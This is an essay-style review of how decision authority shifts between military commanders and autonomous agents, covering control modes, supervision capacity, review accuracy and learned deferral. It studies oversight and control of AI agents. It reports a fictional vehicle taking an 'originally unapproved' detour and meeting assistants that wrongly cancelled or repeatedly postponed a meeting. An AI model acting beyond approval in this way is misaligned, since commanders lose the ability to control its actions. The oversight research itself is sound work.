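- In **opportunistic** control, they act on whatever stands out, often from habit. The commander deals with the loudest report on the radio.
- In **scrambled** control, they act without a plan and may panic. The commander sends companies to places they have just left.

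The control mode depends largely on subjective time, meaning how much time people think they have, and on competence, which Hollnagel divides into the actions a person can carry out and the plans or rules of thumb the person has for guiding them. A wrong action in scrambled control uses up time and leaves the goal further away, so the person feels more rushed, while a correct one brings the goal closer and improves control.

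Available time alone is therefore a poor trigger for moving control. Two minutes may be enough for an officer who has rehearsed the situation to exercise tactical control, but may leave a newcomer scrambling. An agent that takes over routine work can save a commander time, but if the handover comes with a page of alerts, reading them may take longer than the time saved.

In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran what they consider the first independent test of the model. They asked 24 teams of four people to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour. Half the teams sat together, and half worked in separate rooms with video and telephone links. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the model's control modes. A second researcher coded three of the tapes, and their codes agreed fairly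 closely (rank correlation 0.79).

The model predicts that people move through the modes in order. Of the 280 moves the researchers counted, 275 were between neighbouring modes, and no team went straight from strategic to scrambled control or back. Teams that sat together generally had better control. They spent more time in tactical control than one of the two groups of separated teams, and less time in scrambled control than the other.

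If control decays step by step, a team could in principle hand work to an agent before its control becomes scrambled. The result is weaker evidence of stepwise decay than it looks, because a coder who rates every minute on an ordered scale will tend to record small steps. The team may also have little warning. Teams fell from opportunistic to scrambled control 44 times, but ratings made once a minute can't show whether the change took a minute or a few seconds. Three-quarters of the participants were students, and none had an autonomous agent to hand work to.

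### Why a fixed division may fail

The most general argument for letting control shift comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he imagines a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator that tries to keep the outcome acceptable. The source first chooses a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and chooses a column.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
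|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose only outcome *a* is acceptable. A regulator with all three responses can always get it by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. A regulator that always uses α gets *b*, *a* or *c* depending only on the disturbance, so its outcomes vary as much as they would with no regulator.

Ashby then generalises. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with three responses to nine disturbances cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than 9/3, or three. With variety measured on a logarithmic scale, the law of requisite variety is

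V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby wrote that "variety can destroy variety", meaning that varied responses can counter varied disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, *K*, which people who quote the law often leave out. Buffering absorbs some disturbances without any response, as a tortoise's shell absorbs many kinds of blow. It lowers the minimum variety of outcomes to V(disturbances) − V(responses) − *K*, so a battalion with thick armour and a large reserve can get by with fewer kinds of response.

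People and agents can respond in many different ways even when the division of control between them is fixed. The law applies when a situation needs a response that the current division cannot produce in time. Suppose the battalion commander must approve every drone movement. This works when vehicles appear once an hour, but not when six groups appear at once. If the agent always decides, it can handle the six groups, but it may have no suitable response to refugees crossing at the ford. Neither arrangement covers both cases, but a team that can switch between them might.

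Ashby's law of requisite variety sets only a minimum for the range of responses a team needs. A team with plenty of responses can still choose the wrong one, so the law supports having more than one division of control available but does not establish when to use each. Ashby also shows that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A commander who has authority over forty drones but can absorb reports from only five does not control all forty.

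Agents added to cope with complexity also increase the variety that somebody has to control. *Cyber C2* (2024), a paper on command in cyberspace, points out that software agents operating there are themselves part of cyberspace and so make it more varied.

### Who may change the division

Changing the division is itself a decision, and somebody must have the right to make it. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, built a flight simulator that allows several answers. The pilot can switch on an autopilot, the AI can recommend a takeover that the pilot accepts or rejects, or the AI can take control when preset criteria are met. (Their pilot study left out the last of these.)

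In an adaptable division, the human operator changes who holds control. Barnes and colleagues describe one form in which the operator calls "plays", ready-made software routines for common tactical problems, as a coach does in American football. Responsibility is clear, and the operator knows who has control because they have just assigned it. But calling a play takes attention when the operator has the least to spare. By Hollnagel's account, a commander in scrambled control has the most to gain from handing work over and is the least likely to do it sensibly.

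An operator may also fail to notice that control should change hands. Ashby observes that a good regulator blocks information about disturbances. If an air conditioner works perfectly, nobody indoors can tell how hot it is outside. Similarly, if an agent copes well with growing pressure at the ford, the commander may not notice the pressure until the agent can no longer cope. The commander then takes control late and with little understanding of the situation.

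In an adaptive division, the system changes who holds control. It monitors the environment or the operator's mental state, takes over functions during an overload or emergency, and returns them when conditions are normal. This spares a busy operator from deciding when to switch. But the system can misjudge the operator's state. It may treat calm silence as inattention, or miss an overload because the operator still appears competent. An enemy who learns what causes the switch can also trigger it deliberately.

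Control is harder to divide when agents work in a team. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes a rigid scheme in which an agent made a single, final choice to keep a decision or hand it to a person. When the researchers applied this scheme to a team of agents and people, it failed dramatically. An agent may make a mistake if it keeps the decision, but handing it over may leave the rest of the team waiting for an answer that does not come. A sensible scheme has to weigh the harm from errors against the harm from delay, which researchers have tried to do with formulas.

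The remaining answer is to agree on rules beforehand. In the "contract" that Barnes and colleagues describe, the operator specifies before the mission whose decision takes precedence in which circumstances. In missile defence, for example, an operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the system engages the incoming missile by itself. People write such rules when they have time to think, probably in something close to strategic control, but also when they know least about the situation in which the rules will apply. Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund note that control by advance instruction alone would require perfect knowledge of every possible disturbance, which nobody has.

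Whoever decides when to switch control also has limits, whether it is a tired commander, an agent with an incomplete model or a planner who wrote the rule last month. Appointing another agent to watch over the switch does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to decide when to overrule that agent. The missile-defence rule works fairly well by giving all three a role: planners set the limit, the operator can intervene before it, and the system acts after it. This is possible because the trigger is a single quantity that a radar can measure, whereas no instrument gives a comparable reading of whether the goal has changed.

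Control can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for information on its own initiative. By choosing which sources to query, the agent determines what information the commander has to reason with, and so acquires a decision right that nobody assigned to it. A staff that reviews only formal handovers would miss this shift.

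### The ladder of trust

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, by Chris Baber and colleagues, proposes a more detailed trigger based on how much team members trust each other. Trust here has three parts. Capability is whether a member can do a job now, which includes being in the right place and not being busy. Predictability is how likely the member is to succeed. Integrity is whether the member balances its own goals against the team's and stays within the mission's moral, legal and ethical limits.

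The researchers tried the idea on four software agents exploring a simulated maze. The agents are a leader, a collector of tokens, a user of gates and a neutral helper. Red squares are tokens for the collector but traps for other agents. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The designers define the mission (get through the maze) and its priorities, such as taking little time and collecting many tokens. These can conflict, since a token may require a detour.
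2. They score each agent on each function. An agent gets 3 if it can do the job without help, 2 if it can do it but not reliably, 1 if it can do only parts of it and needs support, and 0 if it cannot do it.
3. During the mission, agents raise or lower their trust in each other as they see how the others perform.
4. When a job comes up, the team considers the most suitable agent first. If the others have little trust in that agent, the job may go to the next most suitable one, provided that it too is likely to act within the limits.
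5. The agents can negotiate the result, which then serves as a contract between the agent doing the job and those it affects.

Suppose the leader steps into a trap. The neutral agent scores 3 for helping teammates, the collector scores 1, and the other two score 0, so the neutral agent should go. But if it has ignored two earlier calls for help, its teammates will trust it less, and the collector may get the job instead.

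This is an improvement on allocating by ability alone, but the collector can do only part of the job. Baber and colleagues do not say how unreliable the neutral agent must be before a weak but willing substitute is the better choice. That threshold cannot be worked out from the scores either, because they only rank levels of ability, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Adding the scores also hides important differences. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, although one is good at gathering tokens and the other cannot gather them at all.

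In the simulation, the combined trust measure rose and fell as the researchers expected, but they had assigned the ability scores themselves and no people took part. A command team would also face the problem that trust follows past performance. For example, an agent that has tracked every trawler correctly for a month will still rank high in trust when the trawlers start laying mines.

### People make the moral decisions

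These schemes reflect a disagreement about which decisions an agent should control at all. The best-known position, meaningful human control, arose from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many people take it to mean that a person must approve each use of force.

Van Diggelen and colleagues say that people must make all moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may still carry out a moral decision a person has already made. For example, a guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits the ship its crew selected. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, or for an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary, and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has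 in interpreting its orders.

People also need enough time and information to exercise meaningful control. If a system leaves a person with an impossible decision at the last second, that person takes the blame for a flaw in the design. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised during it. Prior control allows careful thought but relies on older information, while real-time control uses the latest information but may leave no time to think. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

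The best objection is that real-time control fails in the conditions for which armed forces buy autonomous systems. A person cannot adjust a machine that is out of radio contact or that finishes its work in half a second. Van Diggelen and colleagues can reply that prior control is still possible, but it depends heavily on how well people can decide in advance. They also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and they observe that software which labels contacts as friendly or hostile may well lead to the use of force. Taken literally, their rule would exclude much of the work that command posts most want from agents in maintaining a picture of the situation.

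### Command by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that armed forces should seek command of autonomous systems rather than control. They would extend mission command, the doctrine of leading through commander's intent, to machines. The commander would keep authority over the mission's purpose, and the agent would control how to carry it out within set bounds. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. They add that military organisations already assign responsibility through command.

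A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy air defences prevent helicopters from coming. The commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

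The vehicle soon detects that it is raising more dust than expected. It has the authority to slow down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, so it does so and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this to the commander but is in a radio dead zone. It judges that the detour serves the commander's intent and sets off. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the report and approves the detour.

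The story shows how a division of control might move several times in one mission. It is weaker as an argument because its ending is invented, and in that ending the casualty stays stable and the vehicle turns out to be right. If the soldier had started bleeding again on the detour, following the instruction "concealment before speed" could have been fatal, and the commander had not said when to disregard it. The order also required the vehicle to notify the commander without specifying whether it should wait for an answer, and the chapter later calls the detour "originally unapproved".

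The vehicle also gained authority because it lost contact. That is sensible for an ambulance, but if a weapon worked this way, an enemy could give it more freedom to act by jamming it. The 2012 US directive that Barnes and colleagues quote, by contrast, bars semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact from selecting targets an operator has not already selected.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. They change his "yes and no" to "yes" for commander's intent, orders, initiative and shared understanding, with qualifications for the last two. A fictional vehicle that understands its orders cannot justify that change, although improvements in AI since 2020 might. Hepworth and colleagues agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because the vehicle does not trust the commander, even though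 the commander can have confidence in the vehicle.

They also criticize a stricter version of meaningful human control than TNO's, defining it as direct oversight of a system's actions and the ability to intervene in them. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow people to make decisions in advance, as the commander in the story mostly does. The two groups do disagree about the fallen tree. Choosing between a delay and a greater risk of detection affects whether a soldier lives, so it is a moral decision by TNO's definition. The order is too vague to show whether the commander had already made that decision or the vehicle made it alone.

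### Intent inside the software

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University call the usual requirement for human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time an AI requests approval for a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person little choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that made the AI attractive.

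The proposed alternative, SYNTHComm, builds the commander's intent and limits into the software beforehand as constraints and weights. It represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), in which low frequencies stand for slow-changing factors, such as intent and policy, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to the mission's priorities and acceptable risk, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. Applying W(*f*) to A(*f*) gives the system's observed behaviour.

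The diagnosis is convincing because it fits the case of the frigate officer, who has twenty seconds and only the agent's label to go on. The remedy is much less developed. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or who would set each mission's weights, and they report no test. They also assume that intent changes slowly. In the forest fire, the goal changed as quickly as the wind while the routine of fetching water stayed the same, so a filter that protected the slow components would have protected the wrong goal.

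*Losing the Loop*, published a month earlier by the same authors, presents a version with mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. These would let people correct weights that no longer fit, but would also bring back some of the delay criticized in the later article.

### Decision rights for agents because events outrun people

Norlander's case for giving agents decision rights rests on speed. *Cyber C2* makes a similar case for operations in cyberspace, where it calls autonomous decisions imperative "at least at the lowest levels of control", and extends it to all operations at machine speed. People will also be too few to approve everything agents do if, as Alberts (2017) expected in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, they become a shrinking minority of the intelligent entities in an armed force.

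The strongest reply to the argument from speed is that militaries partly create the need for speed themselves. Annett and Giordano argue in *Losing the Loop* that delays used to force commanders to pause and reflect, and that AI removes those delays. If both sides give agents decision rights to keep up, each makes the other's people slower by comparison. But a commander cannot escape this by staying slow alone, and an incoming missile requires a fast response regardless. The argument from speed therefore works best for narrow defensive tasks and lower-level decisions. It does not support letting an agent decide what kind of situation the team is in.

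*Cyber C2* also limits its agents' freedom. They plan and carry out operations within an intent and a scope of authority that people have written in a form machines can interpret. This approach therefore also needs a commander who can specify both in enough detail beforehand.

### Can a commander state intent fully enough in advance?

Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are firing from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw and give up the position. An intent such as "secure the village and protect civilians" does not determine which option is right, and the legal principles of distinction and proportionality don't help much either. A planner could add a rule about buildings, but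 the right choice might depend on washing on a balcony or on what a neighbour said that morning.

Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund raise the same difficulty for military planning in general. Other researchers had suggested designing information systems around a commander's concept of the operation. The three answer that commanders rarely know this concept in advance, and usually have only a general understanding of an unfamiliar situation beforehand.

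Supporters of command by intent can fairly respond that human subordinates don't receive complete instructions either. Mission command exists because orders can't cover every situation, so lieutenants fill the gaps with training, shared culture and some idea of what their commander would want. Even these can fail. In a large Swedish forest fire that Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund describe, the commanders lost contact with their fire brigades. The firefighters carried on with their own local assumptions about how to coordinate, and some were surrounded by fire. Luckily, nobody was seriously hurt.

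It therefore matters how an agent fills gaps in its orders and whether its commander can predict this. Hepworth and colleagues give an example that counts against their own proposal. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers take this for loyalty, but it is a quirk in how the software weighs familiar data. Soldiers who misunderstand why a machine behaves as it does will also misjudge what it will do in situations its orders don't cover. The joint training that Hepworth and colleagues recommend should help, but it can cover only situations that somebody thought to rehearse.

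It seems that commanders can't fully state their intent in advance for decisions like the one about the apartment building, but they can come close for keeping a truck within 5% of its schedule. In cases between these, a commander can partly fill the gaps by also stating what the agent should do when it reaches a limit and nobody answers. The best default depends on the harm that waiting would cause. A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier should probably keep moving, because stopping could kill the patient. An armed drone that loses contact near the apartment building should hold its fire, because the soldiers can still withdraw and nobody can undo a strike on a family.

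## Mathematical models of a team whose members are both limited

Choosing what an agent should do by default when nobody answers means roughly estimating how likely an answer is, how much better it would be than the agent's own choice, and how much harm the delay would do. Researchers have developed formulas for calculations like this, including how many agents one person can supervise, when checking an agent's work improves it, and when a decision should pass between a person and an agent.

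### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of agents or vehicles that one person can effectively supervise. It depends on two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back up to standard. Each robot therefore takes IT seconds of attention out of every NT + IT seconds, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, obtain fan-out by inverting that fraction:

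FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, express the number of robots one person can control as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first runs alone.

Suppose a drone can search alone for 180 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of an operator's attention. Fan-out is 180/45 + 1 = 5. The operator spends 180 seconds on the other four drones and returns to the first just in time. With a sixth drone, each would wait 45 seconds in every round.

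The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone for as long as the person needs to serve the others. One drone that needs help every minute would make the five-drone team unworkable, however reliable the other four were.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time, WT, because a drone in trouble may have to wait for the operator:

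FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each drone waits 15 seconds, fan-out drops to 180/60 + 1 = 4. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. (Cummings and Mitchell count the operator's thinking time as part of the interaction.)

They measured these delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem and 35 seconds in a queue. Including the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. The reduction was still 36% when the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. One version of the software recommended changes to the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the aircraft.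 Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, and it may still be too high. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps should take longer as the team grows. If every drone after the first adds five seconds to each interaction, the operator in the example can handle only four drones, even with no waiting.

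Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated neglect time by measuring how long robots could run alone, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. They therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out then depends on the person as well as the machine, so a distrustful officer will manage fewer drones than a trusting one. Fan-out also doesn't measure success, since, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a designer can increase neglect time simply by slowing a robot down.

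### When checking an agent's work helps

An operator may have time to check an agent's work and still make it worse. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's output is right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the probability that the output is right is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

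The first term covers correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second covers errors the reviewer repairs. Accuracy without review is *a*, so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Agent right (*a*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.935 |
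| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.885 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.952 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.977 |

With an agent that is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who overturns 5% of its correct outputs, *c*, the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects, must exceed 0.45 for the review to improve accuracy. The reviewer in the first row improves the result, and the one in the second row harms it. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, says that adding a human to a decision process doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which people corrected 35.1% of an AI's errors and overturned 18.4% of its correct advice, which left the team very slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

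If the agent improves to 97% and *f* stays at 0.05, no value of *c* is high enough for review to reduce the number of errors. In 1,000 outputs there are only 30 errors to catch, while the reviewer wrongly overrides about 48 correct ones. This comparison gives every mistake equal weight. If the agent chooses routes for supply trucks, and a bad route wastes about as much time as a needless detour, review does more harm than good. But if the trucks start carrying evacuees through a mined area, the commander may judge an uncorrected error to be five times as bad as a wrong override. Then *c* need only exceed about 0.32 for review to be worthwhile, even with the same agent and reviewer.

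The last row of the table shows another way out. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which separates how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) from how readily the reviewer reports an error (response bias). A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is

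*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer with *c* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05 has a *d*′ of about 2.5. If the same reviewer demands stronger evidence before overruling the agent, so that *f* falls to 0.01, *c* falls to about 0.56. That is a poorer catch rate, yet it raises the 97% agent's accuracy to 97.7%. As agents improve, then, reviewers may need to overrule them more reluctantly, even if they can still recognise errors as well as before.

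Reviewers also have limited time, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the time the reviewer has. If an officer receives 40 outputs an hour and needs two minutes for each, an hour's outputs take 80 minutes to review. Reviewing 30 properly and letting ten through unchecked gives an accuracy of about 0.926 in the table's first case. If the officer instead hurries through all 40 and haste cuts *c* to 0.30, accuracy falls to 0.885, which is worse than no review at all. An order to check everything can therefore be harmful when there is too much to check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that gave examiners fewer hours per application led them to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

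Even a perfect check may not be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a task in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error exceeds the break-even rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer was an AI model that nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even rate. People may behave differently, particularly when nobody tells them the error rate.

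### When to hand a decision over and take it back

The models so far assume that the reviewer always answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe model people who may answer late or never. They describe a transfer-of-control strategy as a sequence of steps. For example, H(5)A means that the human is asked first, and if the human has not decided within five minutes, the agent decides. A step marked D changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, for instance by postponing a meeting.

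The value of a decision is its expected quality minus the cost of having waited for it. If quality doesn't change with time, the expected value of asking a person and taking control back at time *T* is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*)[*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of decisions by the human and the agent, and *W*(*t*) is the penalty for waiting until *t*. The integral covers cases where the human answers by *T*, and the last term covers cases where the agent has to decide.

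Suppose an agent sees vehicles approaching the ford and asks the battalion commander whether to move a company there. For illustration, let the commander's decision be worth 10 and the agent's 6. The commander takes five minutes to answer on average, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. Waiting *t* minutes subtracts 0.1*t*² from the value, so each extra minute does more harm as the vehicles get closer. The expected value is 6 if the agent decides at once and 5 if it waits indefinitely. If it waits up to four minutes for an answer before deciding itself, the expected value is about 7.2, the highest any time limit gives.

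The four minutes come from comparing the expected gain from waiting a moment longer with the added cost. With a constant answer rate *r*, the agent should take control back when the cost of waiting starts to rise faster than *r*(*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ), which is 0.8 per minute in the example. If the cost rose by a steady 0.5 per minute, the agent should wait indefinitely, however large the total became.

If the radio fails or the enemy jams it, *r* is zero and, under the formula, the agent decides immediately. But users of the model can rule out actions in chosen circumstances regardless of the formula's result, so a commander could stop an armed drone from firing while it is out of contact.

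Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe tested the approach on software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. An earlier version learned rules from its users and followed the strategy H(5)A. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not answer in time. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The replacement planned several steps ahead and weighed the harm from delay and error. It monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months without repeating mistakes of this kind. In simulations with randomly chosen teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

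The assistants asked for help most often when the penalty for changing a meeting was moderate. They could safely make changes with a small penalty on their own and reject those with a very large one. A rule that an agent should always ask more often as the stakes rise would not fit this pattern. However, the researchers assumed that users' answers were always correct, so their model includes people's slowness but not their mistakes.

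### Training an agent to pass on cases

Learned deferral uses past decisions to predict which cases a person would handle better. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in this form. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions. For a case *x*, the classifier *h*(*x*) gives the agent's answer, and the "rejector" *r*(*x*) is 0 if the agent should decide and 1 if the person should. With *y* as the true answer and *m* as the person's, training tries to minimise the average of

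(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × [*m* ≠ *y*],

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The best rejector defers whenever the person is more likely than the agent to be right about that particular case. Training can't easily minimise a count of errors directly, because the count changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute and prove that minimising it leads to the same best decisions.

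An unsure agent shouldn't always defer, because the person may do even worse on that case. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80% of cases are routine. The agent gets 99% of the routine cases and 54% of the unusual ones right, while the person gets 96% and 75%. Alone, the agent is right 90% of the time and the person about 92%. If the agent passes on only the unusual cases, the team is right about 94% of the time and the person handles a fifth of the cases. The person may also know things the agent doesn't. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes that this can let a person beat even the best possible classifier.

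The most accurate agent is not necessarily the best one for such a team. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who accepts an AI's confident answers and checks the doubtful ones. A slightly less accurate AI can be more useful to this user if it is both confident and correct in more cases, and its mistakes fall among the answers the user checks anyway.

Learned deferral needs a record of the person's decisions, and that record can go out of date within a single watch. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most methods for treating human performance as constant. It models accuracy as rising with practice and then falling with fatigue, so each case the agent defers affects how well the person handles later ones. If fatigue reduced the person's accuracy on unusual cases from 75% to 50%, the agent in the example should stop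 deferring them.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks changes in a person from their record of correct and incorrect decisions, and improved on standard deferral in tasks that included reading chest X-rays. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for changes in availability as well as accuracy. This is much closer to conditions in a command post, where the best-informed officer may be asleep or out of contact. But the fatigue model relies on simulated people, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* acknowledges that data from real working sessions are needed.

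### Guiding an operator's attention

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) compared software that enforces a model's recommendations with software that only displays them. In the simulation, one person had eight minutes to direct robots that collected tokens from a building, and lost a point for each robot left inside. In a first study, 16 people scored best with four to six robots. People with eight robots could have left some unused, but only three did.

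From these results, the researchers built a model of how robots performed with and without attention, how long people took to choose the next robot and which one they chose. They then searched for a better order for serving the robots. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed that order.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. They chose the next robot themselves, chose with the model's recommendations highlighted, or had the software choose for them. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.609). A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's predictions less accurate. Even after the researchers corrected for this, the model predicted better performance in the automatic mode than participants achieved.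 People took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot than in the first study, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen.

Eight of the twelve participants preferred the highlighted recommendations, and eight liked the automatic mode least, although participants reported a lower workload in that mode. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should "guide rather than dictate" where operators direct their attention. The failed predictions are good evidence against dictating, but the case for guiding is weaker because it rests mainly on participants' preferences and their comments that the highlights drew attention to robots they might have missed. With twelve participants, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest difference in scores.

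### Assumptions that fail in war

The simplest versions of these models assume that people and agents make independent errors, that the team knows how accurate each side is, and that the environment doesn't respond to what the team does. The last assumption may not hold in combat, because an enemy changes conditions on purpose.

People and machines often find the same cases difficult. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This worked better than giving people the AI's advice. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it in 71% of disagreements, while people given correct advice followed it only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people's independent choices tended to resemble its own. Showing people the agent's answers can add to this problem. In *Toward Human-AI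 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. An agent would defer low-confidence cases like these to a person, so it may be better to pass them on without the agent's guess.

An enemy can exploit weaknesses that the agent and its reviewer share. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Eighty are simple slips, of which the reviewer catches 95%, and 20 result from deception, of which the reviewer catches 5%. The reviewer therefore catches 77% of all errors, so *c* is 0.77. If the enemy then causes 100 more errors by deception, *c* falls to 0.41, although the reviewer is as good as before at catching each type of error. If the reviewer also makes 5% of correct outputs wrong (*f*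 = 0.05), 158 outputs are wrong after review. A staff that noticed the agent's decline but still relied on the old catch rate would expect only 86.

The staff may not know a reviewer's catch rate well. An agent that is 97% accurate makes about 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. If a reviewer catches 45% of those errors in an exercise, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%. That range includes the 32% needed for review to be worthwhile when an error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, so even a fairly large exercise may not show whether review is worthwhile. In combat, the staff may learn only much later, or never, whether a trawler was laying mines. Methods that adapt to a person's record of correct decisions would then have little data to use.

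The last assumption is the hardest to fix by collecting data. The Australian Army article *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* warns against the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of attributing other people's deliberate actions to chance. Suppose a convoy takes one hour by a fast road and two by a slow one, and an ambush on either adds four hours. If past ambushes hit one fast-road trip in ten and no slow-road trips, the fast road takes 1.4 hours on average, so an agent that treats ambushes as chance will always choose it. Once the enemy notices, every trip can take five hours. The solution from game theory, which studies decisions that affect each other, is to choose between the roads at random with equal probability. The average trip then takes 3.5 hours whichever road the enemy ambushes, provided it can ambush only one at a time.

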